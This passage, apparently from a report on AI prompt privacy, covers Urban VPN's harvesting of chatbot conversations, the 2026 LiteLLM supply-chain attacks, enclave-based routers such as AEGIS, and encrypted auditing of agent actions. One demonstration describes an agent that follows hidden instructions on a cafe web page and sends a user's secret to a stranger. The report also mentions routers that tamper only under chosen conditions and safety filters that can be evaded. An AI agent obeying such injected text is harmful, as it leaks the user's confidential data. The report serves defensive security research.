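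Urban VPN did disclose the collection in its privacy policy, which it had updated on 25 June 2025, two weeks before the new version came out. According to the policy, the company collected AI prompts and outputs as part of users' browsing data. The company added, "We also disclose the AI prompts for marketing analytics purposes." It also named BiScience as a recipient of raw browsing data, which BiScience turned into "insights" to use commercially and share with business partners.

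The company wrote that it tried to filter out personal details but couldn't guarantee that it would remove them all. This caveat was realistic, given how much the redaction tools in the LLM-Redactor tests missed.

Users were more likely to read the store page or the consent prompt, which gave a different impression. According to Koi, the consent prompt mentioned "ChatAI communication" but presented the processing as a form of protection. People who installed the extension before July 2025 never saw this version. New users had to accept everything or do without the VPN.

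On the Chrome Web Store's *Urban VPN Proxy* page, the developer declared that it handled users' location, web history and website content, and that it didn't sell their data to third parties "outside of the approved use cases". The declaration didn't mention AI conversations. On the store's *Urban Browser Guard* page, last updated in March 2025, the company had been more open about ordinary browsing data, explaining that it shared this data with affiliates and partners for commercial use, in aggregated and anonymised form.

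### How solid Koi's findings are

Koi's analysis of the code is good evidence of what left the browser, but it can't show what Urban VPN or BiScience did with the conversations afterwards. Koi wrote that the data was "sold to advertisers", but the code doesn't establish this, and the privacy policy probably doesn't either. Antipov reports that it is not publicly known how much data was passed to third parties, or on what terms.

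Koi also had a commercial reason to publish an alarming report, which ended with an invitation to book a demonstration of its product. According to Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* (2026), the videoconferencing company MeetingTV has since sued Koi over another report, which linked MeetingTV's websites to a Chinese hacking operation. By then, Koi had removed one of the company's domains from that report and acknowledged that it had no evidence of a connection. Palo Alto Networks, which bought Koi in April 2026, defends the research.

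This is a reason for caution about Koi's wider claims. But Koi is not the only source for the central finding about Urban VPN, whose own policy describes collecting prompts and answers and using them for marketing.

### What the stores, the company and the courts did

Google and Microsoft had given seven of the eight extensions a "Featured" badge, meant to mark good quality. Koi notes that Google's staff review an extension before awarding the badge, and concludes that they either missed the code or saw no problem with it. The staff may also have reviewed a version from before July 2025. In that case the badge was accurate when Google awarded it and became misleading after an automatic update.

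Google's store policy also forbids developers from transferring or selling user data to data brokers. According to The Hacker News, an anonymous researcher had already accused BiScience in January 2025 of using exceptions in Google's policies to collect people's browsing history.

After Koi's report, Google removed its badges from the extensions, and by 18 December all four products were gone from the Chrome store. Microsoft said it was investigating and removed its badges too, and the Edge versions were gone by 23 December. It isn't clear whether the stores removed the extensions or the developer withdrew them. Koi researcher Idan Dardikman told The Hacker News that the loss of the badges suggested Google had acted, but Google hadn't confirmed it.

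Urban Cyber Security denied on its blog that it had collected conversations covertly. The dispute is partly about what counts as covert, since the company can point to its privacy policy and consent prompt, while its critics can point to the automatic update and the store page.

The case took almost a year to reach a court. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Urban VPN under legal scrutiny* reported that lawyers were investigating whether three of the extensions had captured and shared Californians' AI chats without consent. On 3 December, a federal court in Northern California registered *Rapoport v. Urban Cyber Security Inc.* The plaintiff, a California resident, accuses the company of secretly intercepting his conversations and profiting from them, and also wants to sue on behalf of other users. His claims draw on Koi's investigation, so they don't independently confirm it, and the court has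 not yet made any rulings. No regulator appears to have taken public action.

Urban VPN is still in business. Tom's Guide's *Urban VPN has released its own in-house protocol* covers the launch of a faster connection method on the company's phone apps. Gizmodo found in a review that the company still counted chatbot prompts and replies among the aggregated data it shared with customers.

Gizmodo also found that the Android app limits users to 100 megabytes a day unless they pay or turn on a feature called Safe Browsing. That feature sends Urban VPN the addresses of the pages they visit, their approximate location and a permanent identifier for their device. So the company still offers a security feature that also supplies it with data, although the exchange is easier to recognise here.

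### Resellers and professional inspectors

These cases show that some operators with access to other people's AI traffic misuse it, and that their customers usually can't tell. The Urban VPN case also shows that a company can advertise protection while collecting the same text for marketing, with the permission buried in a policy.

These two studies can't be used to estimate how often professional inspection firms misuse traffic, because neither tested the kind of company a law firm would normally hire to scan its prompts. Liu and colleagues drew their sample from marketplaces and public communities where anyone can offer access, often for free. Someone who gives away a service that costs money to run needs another source of income, and an anonymous seller has little reputation to lose. Wu and colleagues chose more conventional resellers but excluded services that sell only to businesses.

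There is good reason to expect better from such a company, because its customers know its name and can sue it for breaking a contract. A scandal could also cost it far more than it would earn from selling prompts, and large customers can demand audits before they sign.

Still, Urban VPN had some of the same marks of respectability. It was a registered company with millions of users, excellent reviews, a published privacy policy and a badge from Google. But it lacked a customer with the knowledge and bargaining power to object. A law firm that hires an inspection service can check whether the policy permits sharing prompts with affiliates, have any such permission removed from the contract, and ask to approve later changes before they take effect.

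## A trusted gateway breached: LiteLLM in 2026

Attackers can steal the data a gateway holds even if its operator is honest. In 2026, attackers twice put malware in new releases of LiteLLM, a widely used AI gateway, and also exploited flaws in the gateway itself. There is strong evidence that they stole credentials from many companies. Several of the incidents could also have given them access to prompts, but hardly any public evidence shows that they took them.

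### What LiteLLM does

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets an application call more than 100 AI models in a single format, according to its documentation. A developer can build it into a program as a library, or a company can run it as a gateway for all its applications. Penligent, a security vendor, lists budgets, central logging and safety checks among the gateway's functions. The gateway also issues virtual keys, which work only at the gateway, so applications never handle the AI providers' real keys.

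Many companies run the gateway on their own machines, so LiteLLM's developers never receive their prompts. These companies still have to trust the developers, because a malicious update has the same access to prompts and keys as a genuine one.

### A safety check that copied keys into logs

The first incident was a logging error, not an attack. A request to the gateway carries headers, lines of technical information that accompany the text, and one of them usually contains the caller's key. The gateway needs the headers while it handles the request but isn't supposed to log them. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026), dated 18 March, explains that if a safety check written by a customer returned the whole request instead of a short verdict, the gateway logged all of it, including readable keys.

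The keys could then appear in the spending logs that administrators use and in traces, which are detailed records of each request. Companies often send traces to a separate monitoring system, where anyone with access could read the keys. The whole request presumably included the prompt too, although the report covers only headers. If the law firm had run such a check, its log service could have received a working key as well as the lawyer's memo.

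The fault did not affect companies that had no custom checks or whose checks returned only a verdict. LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.82.3 and advised customers to replace any keys that might be in their logs. The company said the duration of the exposure was unknown and did not report any misuse of the keys.

### The malicious releases of 24 March

Six days later, LiteLLM had a much more serious problem, which began with Trivy, an open-source program that scans software for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy in their release pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and publishes each new version. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack to a campaign that began on 19 March, when attackers compromised Trivy. The tampered scanner gave them LiteLLM's credentials for PyPI, the public index from which developers download Python software.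 On 24 March they used these credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) name three weaknesses in the pipeline. All its steps shared one environment, the publishing credentials were permanently stored there, and the pipeline did not pin Trivy to a known version. Trivy, which LiteLLM had adopted to make its software safer, could therefore read those credentials. Trend Micro also describes how attackers used security tools as a way in during this campaign.

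The malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, administrators' server login keys, and environment variables (settings where programs often keep keys). According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), it sent what it found to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. Schaumann's public notice, *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026), which reproduced the official advisory, added that the malware installed a backdoor. Attackers could have used a backdoor on a gateway machine to read prompts as they passed through, but neither source reports that they did.

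Sources disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* says two hours or more and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says about three hours. PyPI quarantined the package after 2 hours and 32 minutes, according to the security firm lilMONSTER's summary of PyPI's report.

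The download figures also suggest a longer period. lilMONSTER reports more than 119,000 downloads of malicious versions, though this count seems to include telnyx, another package the same attackers hit that week. Snyk reports that developers download LiteLLM about 3.4 million times a day. At that average rate, there would be only about 94,000 downloads of all LiteLLM versions in 40 minutes. The period was therefore probably closer to two and a half hours.

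Several groups of customers escaped:

- users of LiteLLM Cloud, the hosted version;
- companies that ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway and everything it needs;
- anyone who installed the software from its source code on GitHub;
- anyone who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier.

Some developers who had never chosen to install LiteLLM were exposed because another program they used, such as a toolkit for building agents, downloaded it automatically.

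LiteLLM replaced its credentials, hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate, and paused releases. On 30 March it published a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt pipeline with separate environments. It also began signing its Docker images so customers could check that an image came from LiteLLM.

### What the attackers took in March

For months, the public knew what the malware could steal but not how much it had stolen. In August, Hudson Rock (2026), a company that tracks stolen credentials, analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 stolen files. It matched 118,829 sets of data from build machines, which automatically test and assemble software, to 2,488 corporate domains. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) lists Amazon's cloud business, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce among the companies whose domains were matched.

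Another security firm, CloudSEK, used its own sources to reach a similar estimate of more than 2,500 organisations whose credentials the attackers may have obtained, as Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*.

The archive is good evidence that the attackers took secrets from these build machines. It doesn't show that they then broke into all the companies, and Hudson Rock told Cyber Security News as much. Some of the credentials may have expired within hours, while others may have given access to a company's whole cloud account.

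Prompts don't appear in these accounts of the archive. That fits the archive's origin, since a build machine normally holds many keys but few conversations. A stolen provider key mainly lets a thief run AI models at the victim's expense. It doesn't usually reveal earlier prompts, unless the provider stores files or conversations that the key can access. A database password can be worse for privacy, because it may give access to the logs.

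In the autumn, Australian police charged two men whom they allege belong to TeamPCP, the group that researchers linked to the campaign.

### Two flaws in the gateway

In the March attack, criminals added malicious code to LiteLLM. The developers' own code also contained vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit in a running gateway.

The first vulnerability, publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-42208, was in the code that checks a caller's key. An attacker could use it to access the gateway's database. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), an account of a later attack, notes that LiteLLM keeps the keys for AI providers there. If a company also stored the text of requests in the database, the attacker could have read prompts and outputs too.

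LiteLLM learned of the flaw from a researcher through a reward programme it had set up after the March attack. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. LiteLLM fixed it in 1.83.7 before publishing the details, but customers who had yet to upgrade were still vulnerable. On 8 May, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The listing does not show how many gateways the attackers reached or what they copied.

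The flaw also contradicted an assurance LiteLLM gave in March, when Dholakia and Jaff wrote that, according to their investigation so far, nobody could attack the gateway without logging in. The database flaw was already in the software then, and a later release fixed another login bypass, which worked only in certain configurations.

Attackers exploited a second flaw, CVE-2026-42271, later in the spring. LiteLLM's security update on CVE-2026-30623 appears to describe the same weakness under a different number. Someone with a valid key to the gateway could run commands on its host machine through the feature that connects agents to outside tools. From there, an intruder might reach everything the gateway handled, including prompts.

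The key requirement kept strangers out, but it offered only modest protection in a company that had given keys to hundreds of staff. An attacker might also have been able to use a key that the March logging fault had left in a trace. The first stable version with a fix was again 1.83.7, and LiteLLM restricted the feature to administrators.

### October: a malicious release with a genuine signature

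LiteLLM's developers were already under pressure when the next attack came. On 6 October they finished fixing a critical flaw that affected only customers with an enterprise licence. Anyone who could reach such a customer's gateway over the network could become its administrator without logging in, and on some gateways could then run any program.

LiteLLM sent the fix privately to these customers and kept the flaw secret until 27 October. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) explains that attackers can now give a public fix to an AI model and ask which vulnerability it repairs. LiteLLM kept the flaw secret a week longer than planned because it struggled to make sure every affected customer had heard about the fix and installed it. Jensen and colleagues don't mention any attack that used the flaw.

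During this effort, on 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when somebody accidentally published the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company noticed quickly and removed the file, but never cancelled the key.

On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the system, where they found a credential belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account. This credential gave them control of all the company's code. They then collected credentials from two engineers and searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI models.

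Some of the protections on LiteLLM's code worked at first. The attacker tried to redirect the release process to malicious code but couldn't get the change approved, so they used the owner's credential to switch off the restrictions.

A release normally also needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had stolen credentials from two. The rule might not have stopped the attacker anyway, because, as Jensen and Wang point out, the owner's credential could have been used to remove it.

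| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| How the attacker published them | Direct upload with stolen credentials | LiteLLM's own release pipeline |
| Time on PyPI | 40 minutes to three hours, depending on the source | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Downloads | More than 119,000, apparently including telnyx | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker images | Safe | Malicious under four labels for up to 2 hours 34 minutes |
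| Earlier versions | Safe | Safe |

In March, LiteLLM had hoped signatures would protect customers even if someone stole its publishing credentials. But a signature shows only that an image came from LiteLLM's pipeline, which the attacker controlled in October. Customers who had switched to the official Docker image because it was safe in March could also have received the malware. One of the four affected labels was "latest", which many automated systems use to fetch the newest version.

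KIberblick, citing an analysis by the security firm SafeDep, reports that the new malware collected saved browser passwords, cloud credentials and the provider keys in the gateway's database. It also installed a backdoor. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs unrelated to LiteLLM.

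The attackers targeted more than they are known to have stolen. Within about four and a half hours of the release, somebody was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, recognised this as a common crime in which thieves run AI models at the victim's expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. The thieves could have used the backdoor to read prompts, but their known aim was to use AI models for free.

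Enterprise customers who got their software from the new private channel were unaffected. LiteLLM removed every account from its GitHub organisation except one it could be sure of, and began cancelling all its credentials. According to its incident list, LiteLLM stopped signing releases with a stored key in November, so there is no longer a signing key to steal. On its own, this change would probably not have prevented the October release, because the attacker only had to make the pipeline use the key and didn't need to copy it.

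### Why a gateway attracts attackers

A gateway brings a company's AI traffic together, which makes it both useful and worth attacking. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* points out that LiteLLM handles the keys for every provider it connects to, so one break-in can expose a company's accounts with all of them. If the law firm uses five AI providers through one gateway, someone who breaks into the gateway's database may get the keys for all five.

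These keys are also easy to turn into money. To profit from the lawyer's memo, a thief has to find it, understand it and sell it to somebody who cares about the takeover, whereas a working provider key is valuable to anyone who wants free computing. This may explain why the known thefts involved credentials. But a spy or business rival with the same access might target a law firm's prompts instead.

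Logs can also hold credentials that nobody meant to record. While investigating the October attack, LiteLLM found that the coding agent Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub credential in a response, so a gateway that logged responses would store it. LiteLLM at first suspected that the attacker had found the stolen credentials this way. Jensen and Wang's final account describes a different route, but the risk is still a good reason to keep response text out of logs.

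### One gateway or many scattered keys

Without a gateway, a company's provider keys end up in the settings of dozens of applications, on developers' laptops and on build machines, and someone has to keep track of them. A well-run gateway can keep the real keys in one place and give each application a virtual key with its own spending limit. If an application leaks its virtual key, the company can cancel it without affecting the other applications. After a larger breach, the company has one known set of provider keys to replace.

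The March thefts support this argument. The data that Hudson Rock matched to companies came from build machines, and companies that ran their gateway from the official Docker image were not affected. So the best-documented theft was of scattered keys, although the criminals reached them through gateway software. The database flaw and the October malware, however, are evidence against gateways, since both could expose the central store.

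Pinning, which means naming the exact version of a program to install, would have prevented infection in both attacks. The official Docker image was safe in March because it pinned its components. According to lilMONSTER, between 40% and 50% of users had not pinned LiteLLM, so they received the newest version. A company that waited a day before installing new releases would also have avoided both attacks, because the malicious versions were gone within hours each time.

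But a company that pins a version also keeps that version's flaws. After the March attack, LiteLLM told customers that they could safely stay on 1.82.6, which was free of malware but contained the database flaw that attackers were exploiting by May. Jensen and colleagues now assume that attacks begin as soon as a fix is public, so a day's delay could be harmful too. A company that runs its own gateway therefore needs someone who can tell an urgent fix from a routine update and install the fix quickly. A small firm may not have such a person, which is one good reason to pay an outside operator, even though the operator can read the firm's prompts.

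## Sealed hardware: the AEGIS router

A company can hire an outsider to run its AI gateway without giving them access to the plaintext if the part that handles text runs in an enclave. An enclave is a region of a processor that the computer's operator should be unable to read or alter. Xie and colleagues built such a gateway, AEGIS, in response to the misuse of real routers. AEGIS adds about six milliseconds to a typical request and hides prompts and answers from its operator. But it doesn't inspect them, and it depends on a type of hardware that researchers have broken several times.

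### How a customer checks a sealed program

A dishonest operator could load an enclave with a program that copies every prompt, so the customer needs to know which program is inside. When an enclave loads a program, the hardware computes a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The hardware can then produce an attestation, a signed statement that includes this fingerprint. AEGIS uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so the signature traces back to Amazon.

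The customer also has to check that the fingerprint belongs to code somebody has read. The router's operator publishes the sealed program's source code with exact instructions for building it, and records the release in a public log that nobody can edit without being detected. The customer, or a coding agent working for them, reads the code, builds the program and computes its fingerprint. If it matches the published fingerprint, the customer's software stores it. The log makes it hard for the operator to show auditors one program and run another for a particular customer.

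### One request through AEGIS

Suppose the law firm sends the lawyer's memo through AEGIS. The chat application passes it to the sidecar, a small program on the lawyer's machine.

1. The sidecar connects to the enclave and sends a random number that it has never used before.
2. The enclave returns an attestation that contains the program's fingerprint, the random number and a code derived from the enclave's TLS certificate. The random number proves that the attestation is new. The certificate proves that the TLS connection ends inside this enclave, not at another machine in front of it.
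3. The sidecar checks all of this. If anything is wrong, it sends nothing. Otherwise, it sends the memo.
4. The enclave decrypts the memo. It sends the firm's gateway credential and a few labels, such as the name of the model, to the host, the operator's ordinary machine. The host checks the firm's account and replies with the name of an approved route and a credential for the AI provider.
5. The enclave looks up the route in a list of addresses inside the checked program, opens a second TLS connection to that address and forwards the memo unchanged.
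6. The answer comes back the same way, and the enclave tells the host how many tokens to bill.

Some other sealed gateways let the customer check the attestation only after sending the prompt, so if the check fails, the prompt has already gone to the wrong program. A late check is also risky for an agent, which may start a tool call before the rest of the answer arrives. AEGIS sends every piece of the answer over the connection that the sidecar has already verified.

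The host can only pick from the routes in the program, of which the tested version had three, so it can't redirect the memo to a server of the operator's choice. None of the 18 fields in the messages between the enclave and the host can carry a network address or any of the memo's text.

### What the tests found

Xie and colleagues first tried four kinds of misuse on an ordinary router, and all of them worked:

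- rewriting a tool call;
- replacing a software package with a malicious one that has a similar name;
- tampering only under chosen conditions, so that testers don't notice;
- searching the traffic for credentials.

AEGIS blocked all four, as expected, because each requires plaintext that the host no longer has. In a more informative test, the researchers recorded the traffic that crossed the host during a live answer to see whether any plaintext escaped, and found only encrypted data.

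A customer needs to trust 851 lines of code in the sealed program, plus shared tools that many other projects use. The program is short because it only forwards text. By a slightly broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines, while the most similar open-source gateway has 10,434 because it also chooses providers and handles payments inside the enclave.

The researchers planted ten faults, each in a separate copy of the code, to test whether a customer could realistically audit it. OpenAI's Codex found eight and Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten. Neither agent reported a fault in the clean version. Xie and colleagues reasonably treat this as a sign that coding agents can review a program of this size, but not as proof that an audit would find every fault. A malicious author would probably hide a fault more carefully than the researchers did.

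The median delay for a small request was 5.7 milliseconds. The same program took 3.7 milliseconds without an enclave, so the enclave added two. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for a four-megabyte request, which might be a prompt with several images. Opening a verified connection added 12 milliseconds once per session. A call to an AI model takes about a second, so few users would notice these delays.

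AEGIS supports the request formats of OpenAI, Google's Gemini and OpenRouter, which resells many models. The researchers sent 100 requests to each service through AEGIS, and all 300 succeeded.

### What the operator still learns

The host must know enough to run the accounts. For the lawyer's memo, it would learn

- which customer sent the request, and to which provider and model;
- the length of the memo and of the summary;
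- the time of the request and the rhythm in which the answer arrived;
- the number of tokens, and whether the request succeeded.

Earlier researchers reconstructed text from chatbots' encrypted answers using only the size and timing of each piece sent. Xie and colleagues warn that a router's operator is better placed to do this than an outside eavesdropper, because all the traffic passes through the operator's machines. The summary is more exposed than the memo because it arrives in small pieces, while the sidecar sends the memo all at once. The enclave could disguise the sizes by adding padding that the operator couldn't turn off, but AEGIS doesn't do this yet.

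AEGIS also leaves the keys for AI providers on the host. The attackers who targeted LiteLLM mainly took credentials, and AEGIS as built would not have protected the provider keys in a gateway's database, though it would have kept prompts from an intruder who controlled the host. Xie and colleagues suggest a later extension that would encrypt the provider keys with a key that only the enclave holds.

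A malicious update to the sealed program would have a new fingerprint, so the sidecar would reject it. Customers who don't want to rebuild the program for every release can accept any new fingerprint signed with a key they trust. This is convenient, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a malicious update, since the malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 had a genuine signature.

### What AEGIS assumes

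AEGIS assumes that the AI provider is honest. The provider still receives the memo in plaintext, and the design does not stop it from keeping or changing anything. The enclave also relies on ordinary certificate authorities to identify the provider, so a false certificate could lead it to send the memo to an impostor. Xie and colleagues also assume that the hardware is sound, and they exclude physical attacks and side channels, which are indirect leaks through effects such as timing or memory use.

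Research from 2025 and 2026 makes the hardware assumption harder to accept without conditions. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone with hands-on access to a server can extract secrets from its enclaves. Both exploit the way current processors encrypt memory, so a full fix requires new hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that needs no physical access and uses only software to extract a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors.

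A stolen secret of this kind can be worse than a leak from one enclave, because an attacker may be able to forge attestations with it. The customer's sidecar would then receive the right fingerprint and a valid signature, and send the prompt to an unsealed program.

These attacks targeted Intel and AMD technology, not Nitro Enclaves, so they don't show that anyone can break AEGIS. They do show that an enclave's location can matter as much as its design. *TEE Anchor* notes that closely guarded data centers, such as those of cloud providers, resist physical attacks better. A router operator could open a server in its own office, but not one it rents from Amazon. With AEGIS, the law firm largely replaces trust in a small router company with trust in Amazon. That is probably a good trade for most customers, but it won't help someone whose main worry is Amazon or a government that can give Amazon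 orders.

### Safety filters in enclaves

AEGIS forwards a prompt full of passport numbers as it would any other. A firm that also wants inspection could scan prompts on its own machines before the sidecar sends them, or use a gateway that scans them inside the enclave. One such system, Portcullis, masks sensitive details in a prompt and restores them in the answer. Xie and colleagues decided against rewriting prompts because it can break tool calls and would add code that customers have to audit.

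*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used an enclave to prove that a safety filter had run. Someone who chats with another person's AI agent normally has to trust the developer's claim that it has a filter. In this system, the developer puts a published filter in an enclave and loads the private agent afterward, so all the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the filter. The attestation contains the fingerprint of the filter program and a code computed from the question and the answer. The user can check both without seeing how the agent works.

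In simulated attacks, the checks exposed altered filter code in all ten trials, and altered attestations and altered answers in all 100 trials of each. Filtering and answering took 25–38% longer than on an ordinary server, and the sealed server cost about 18 times as much per hour.

The attestation proves that this exact program handled this exact answer, but not that the filter made the right decision. One of the tested filters, Llama Guard 3, missed 46% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. A dishonest developer can also study a public filter and find ways around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

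An attestation doesn't prove that the rules are fair either. An enclave can attest to a filter that blocks criticism of a government as well as to one that blocks malware. Publishing the code at least lets users read the rules, whereas BlindBox hides its rules. But if the filter is itself an AI model, reading the code gives little idea of what the filter will block.

This system also wasn't designed for private inspection. Jin and colleagues did not try to hide prompts from the agent's developer, and in their tests the enclave used an outside service to send the text to Llama Guard, a filter model that was not itself sealed. An inspector who wanted to keep prompts private would have to run the filter model inside an enclave too.

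### AI services whose provider can't read prompts

AEGIS can't protect a prompt from the AI provider, because the provider's model needs the plaintext. Some providers have therefore started running their models in sealed hardware too. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Apple, Google and Meta have such services in production.

Apple announced its version in 2024. *Private Cloud Compute* describes how an iPhone or Mac encrypts a request so that only certain checked servers can decrypt it. The servers delete the request after answering. They have no remote access for administrators and no general-purpose logging, so even staff fixing a breakdown can't read prompts. The device sends data only to servers whose attested software appears in a public log.

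Apple designed for physical attackers from the start. It images the parts of each server before sealing it, and fits a tamper switch. It also prevents an attacker who has broken into one server from steering a particular person's requests to it. Each request carries a single-use credential that doesn't identify the user, and a relay run by another company hides the device's internet address.

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centers, the first time it had used another company's data centers for it. Apple Must's *Apple confirms Private Cloud Compute now works on Google’s cloud* quotes Apple as saying that its requirements "remain exactly the same", although the hardware now includes NVIDIA graphics chips and Intel processors with TDX. TEE.fail affected TDX, so Apple's users now depend partly on Google's physical security. InfoQ (2026) describes the expansion as a preview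 that runs alongside Apple's own servers.

None of Apple's five core requirements for the service concerns abuse, and the design makes abuse hard to investigate. Apple could run an automatic check on each request inside the server. But it keeps no prompts to review and can't tell which requests came from the same person, so it would struggle to notice someone who split a harmful project into many innocent questions.

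### Detecting abuse without reading prompts

OpenAI considers that problem serious enough to need a separate system. Some of its business customers have a Zero Data Retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or outputs. Its automatic safety checks for these customers had looked at one interaction at a time. OpenAI argues that several requests can each look like ordinary research but together reveal preparations for a cyberattack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

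OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions. The stored text stays on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with a key that the customer controls. If the software finds a possible danger, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert, while the customer gets the full details. The one exception is images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for staff to review because US law requires it to report such material.

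The August announcement did not mention enclaves. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI began a pilot with a few business customers in which its models process prompts in attested hardware, with Private Safety Processing alongside. Ordinary ChatGPT users aren't included in either.

Anthropic, by contrast, requires business customers who want its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to let it retain data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Investigators can read stored text when an alert is ambiguous, but the text can also be stolen, or a court can order the company to disclose it. The New York Times obtained such an order for 20 million user chats in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. A company that holds only encrypted text and has no key can hand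 over much less.

A provider that can't read prompts can't have staff check whether an alert is correct, which is where human judgment would be most useful. Suppose the law firm defends someone accused of hacking, and the safety software wrongly flags its questions about the evidence as an attack. OpenAI's staff would see the alert's category and severity but couldn't read the questions to discover the error. The firm could appeal by sharing the text, but then it would lose the confidentiality it had paid for. A real criminal would decline to share the text, and OpenAI would have to decide based on the alert alone.

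Tetali, who heads OpenAI's private computing team, acknowledges such difficulties in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, listing appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved challenges. *FuseFSS* (2026), a paper on a cryptographic way to hide prompts from AI providers, proposes cruder safeguards that don't require reading prompts, such as verifying who may use the model, limiting how often they use it, and checking outputs where the system reveals them anyway.

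Even a short safety alert reveals something about a customer's prompts to the provider, and the customer may want to know exactly what. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring sealed AI services to log any information from a user's data before it leaves the enclave. Each entry records the exact contents, the recipient and the reason, and the user can read the log. A second enclave keeps the log, so the user can detect it if the provider deletes an entry.

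In a demonstration of AEGIS, a user tells an agent a secret and later asks for a cafe's opening hours. The cafe's web page contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and sends the secret to a stranger. The agent's answer mentions only the opening hours, but the log contains the outgoing message. The user reports the leak, and a second AI agent investigates inside the enclave, identifies the web page as the cause, and sends the provider a report that leaves out the secret. In a separate test on tasks with many outside requests, logging slowed the agent by only 0.44%.

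The log doesn't prevent a leak, and it helps only if somebody reads it. A provider could also hide information in an innocent-looking safety alert. Shiina and colleagues assume that a provider would avoid this because others could examine the record later. This assumption is more plausible for a large company than for an anonymous router operator.

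## Auditing encrypted agent actions: SealCall

An enclave hides text from the operator of an inspection service, but the text still exists in readable form inside the operator's hardware. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting the operator compute on data without decrypting it. In October 2026, Luo and colleagues used it to build SealCall, which lets an outside auditor score an agent's proposed actions without being able to read them. In their tests, encryption never changed a decision, but the decisions were not always correct, and SealCall failed badly when an action's safety depended on exactly what the user had allowed.

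### Why an auditor needs so much context

SealCall is meant to reduce audit-induced privacy exposure, the extra visibility that an outside auditor gains by checking an agent's actions. In an example from Luo and colleagues, an office agent is allowed to send a customer only the public version of a quotation. If the agent proposes an email containing a table of prices, the auditor can't detect a violation from the tool's name, because sending email is part of the agent's job. It also has to know what the user allowed and which file the prices came from. If it receives all this in plaintext, it learns the company's internal costs, its customer and part of their correspondence, even if it blocks the email.

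The source of a string can matter as much as the string itself. An address probably belongs to a legitimate recipient if the user typed it, but it may belong to a thief if the agent read it on a web page.

### Who holds the plaintext and the key

Luo and colleagues divide the work among three domains. The agent execution domain runs the agent and hands over each proposed call, with its context, before the call takes effect.

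The user control domain contains the controller, a program that the user trusts. The controller reads the plaintext, holds the secret key and allows or blocks each call. It can run on the user's own machine or on a server that the user trusts.

The audit service domain belongs to the outside auditor. Its server receives encrypted numbers, computes with them and returns encrypted numbers. The auditor has no decryption key and can't release a call.

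This division protects the text only from the auditor. If the agent uses a model from an AI provider, that provider still receives the price list in plaintext.

### From a proposed email to a decision

SealCall uses CKKS, a form of homomorphic encryption named after the initials of its four inventors. With CKKS, a server can add and multiply encrypted numbers. If Enc and Dec stand for encryption and decryption, then

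Dec(Enc(*a*) × Enc(*b*)) ≈ *a* × *b*

The result is approximate because CKKS introduces a tiny rounding error. The audit of one tool call has six steps.

1. **Compress the context.** The controller keeps the task and the proposed call. It searches the history for values that also appear in the call, such as the recipient's address, and keeps a short passage around the first two matches and the latest one. Each passage carries a label with its source. In the tests, the compressed texts had 21.6% as many characters as the originals.
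2. **Turn it into a vector.** A small language model on the controller converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The controller adds facts about the call, such as the tool's name and whether each value came from the task or the history. A trained formula combines everything into a vector *z* of 128 or 256 numbers, scaled to length 1.
3. **Encrypt the vector.** The controller sends Enc(*z*) to the auditor. It can't send *z* itself, because an embedding can reveal sensitive parts of the original text.
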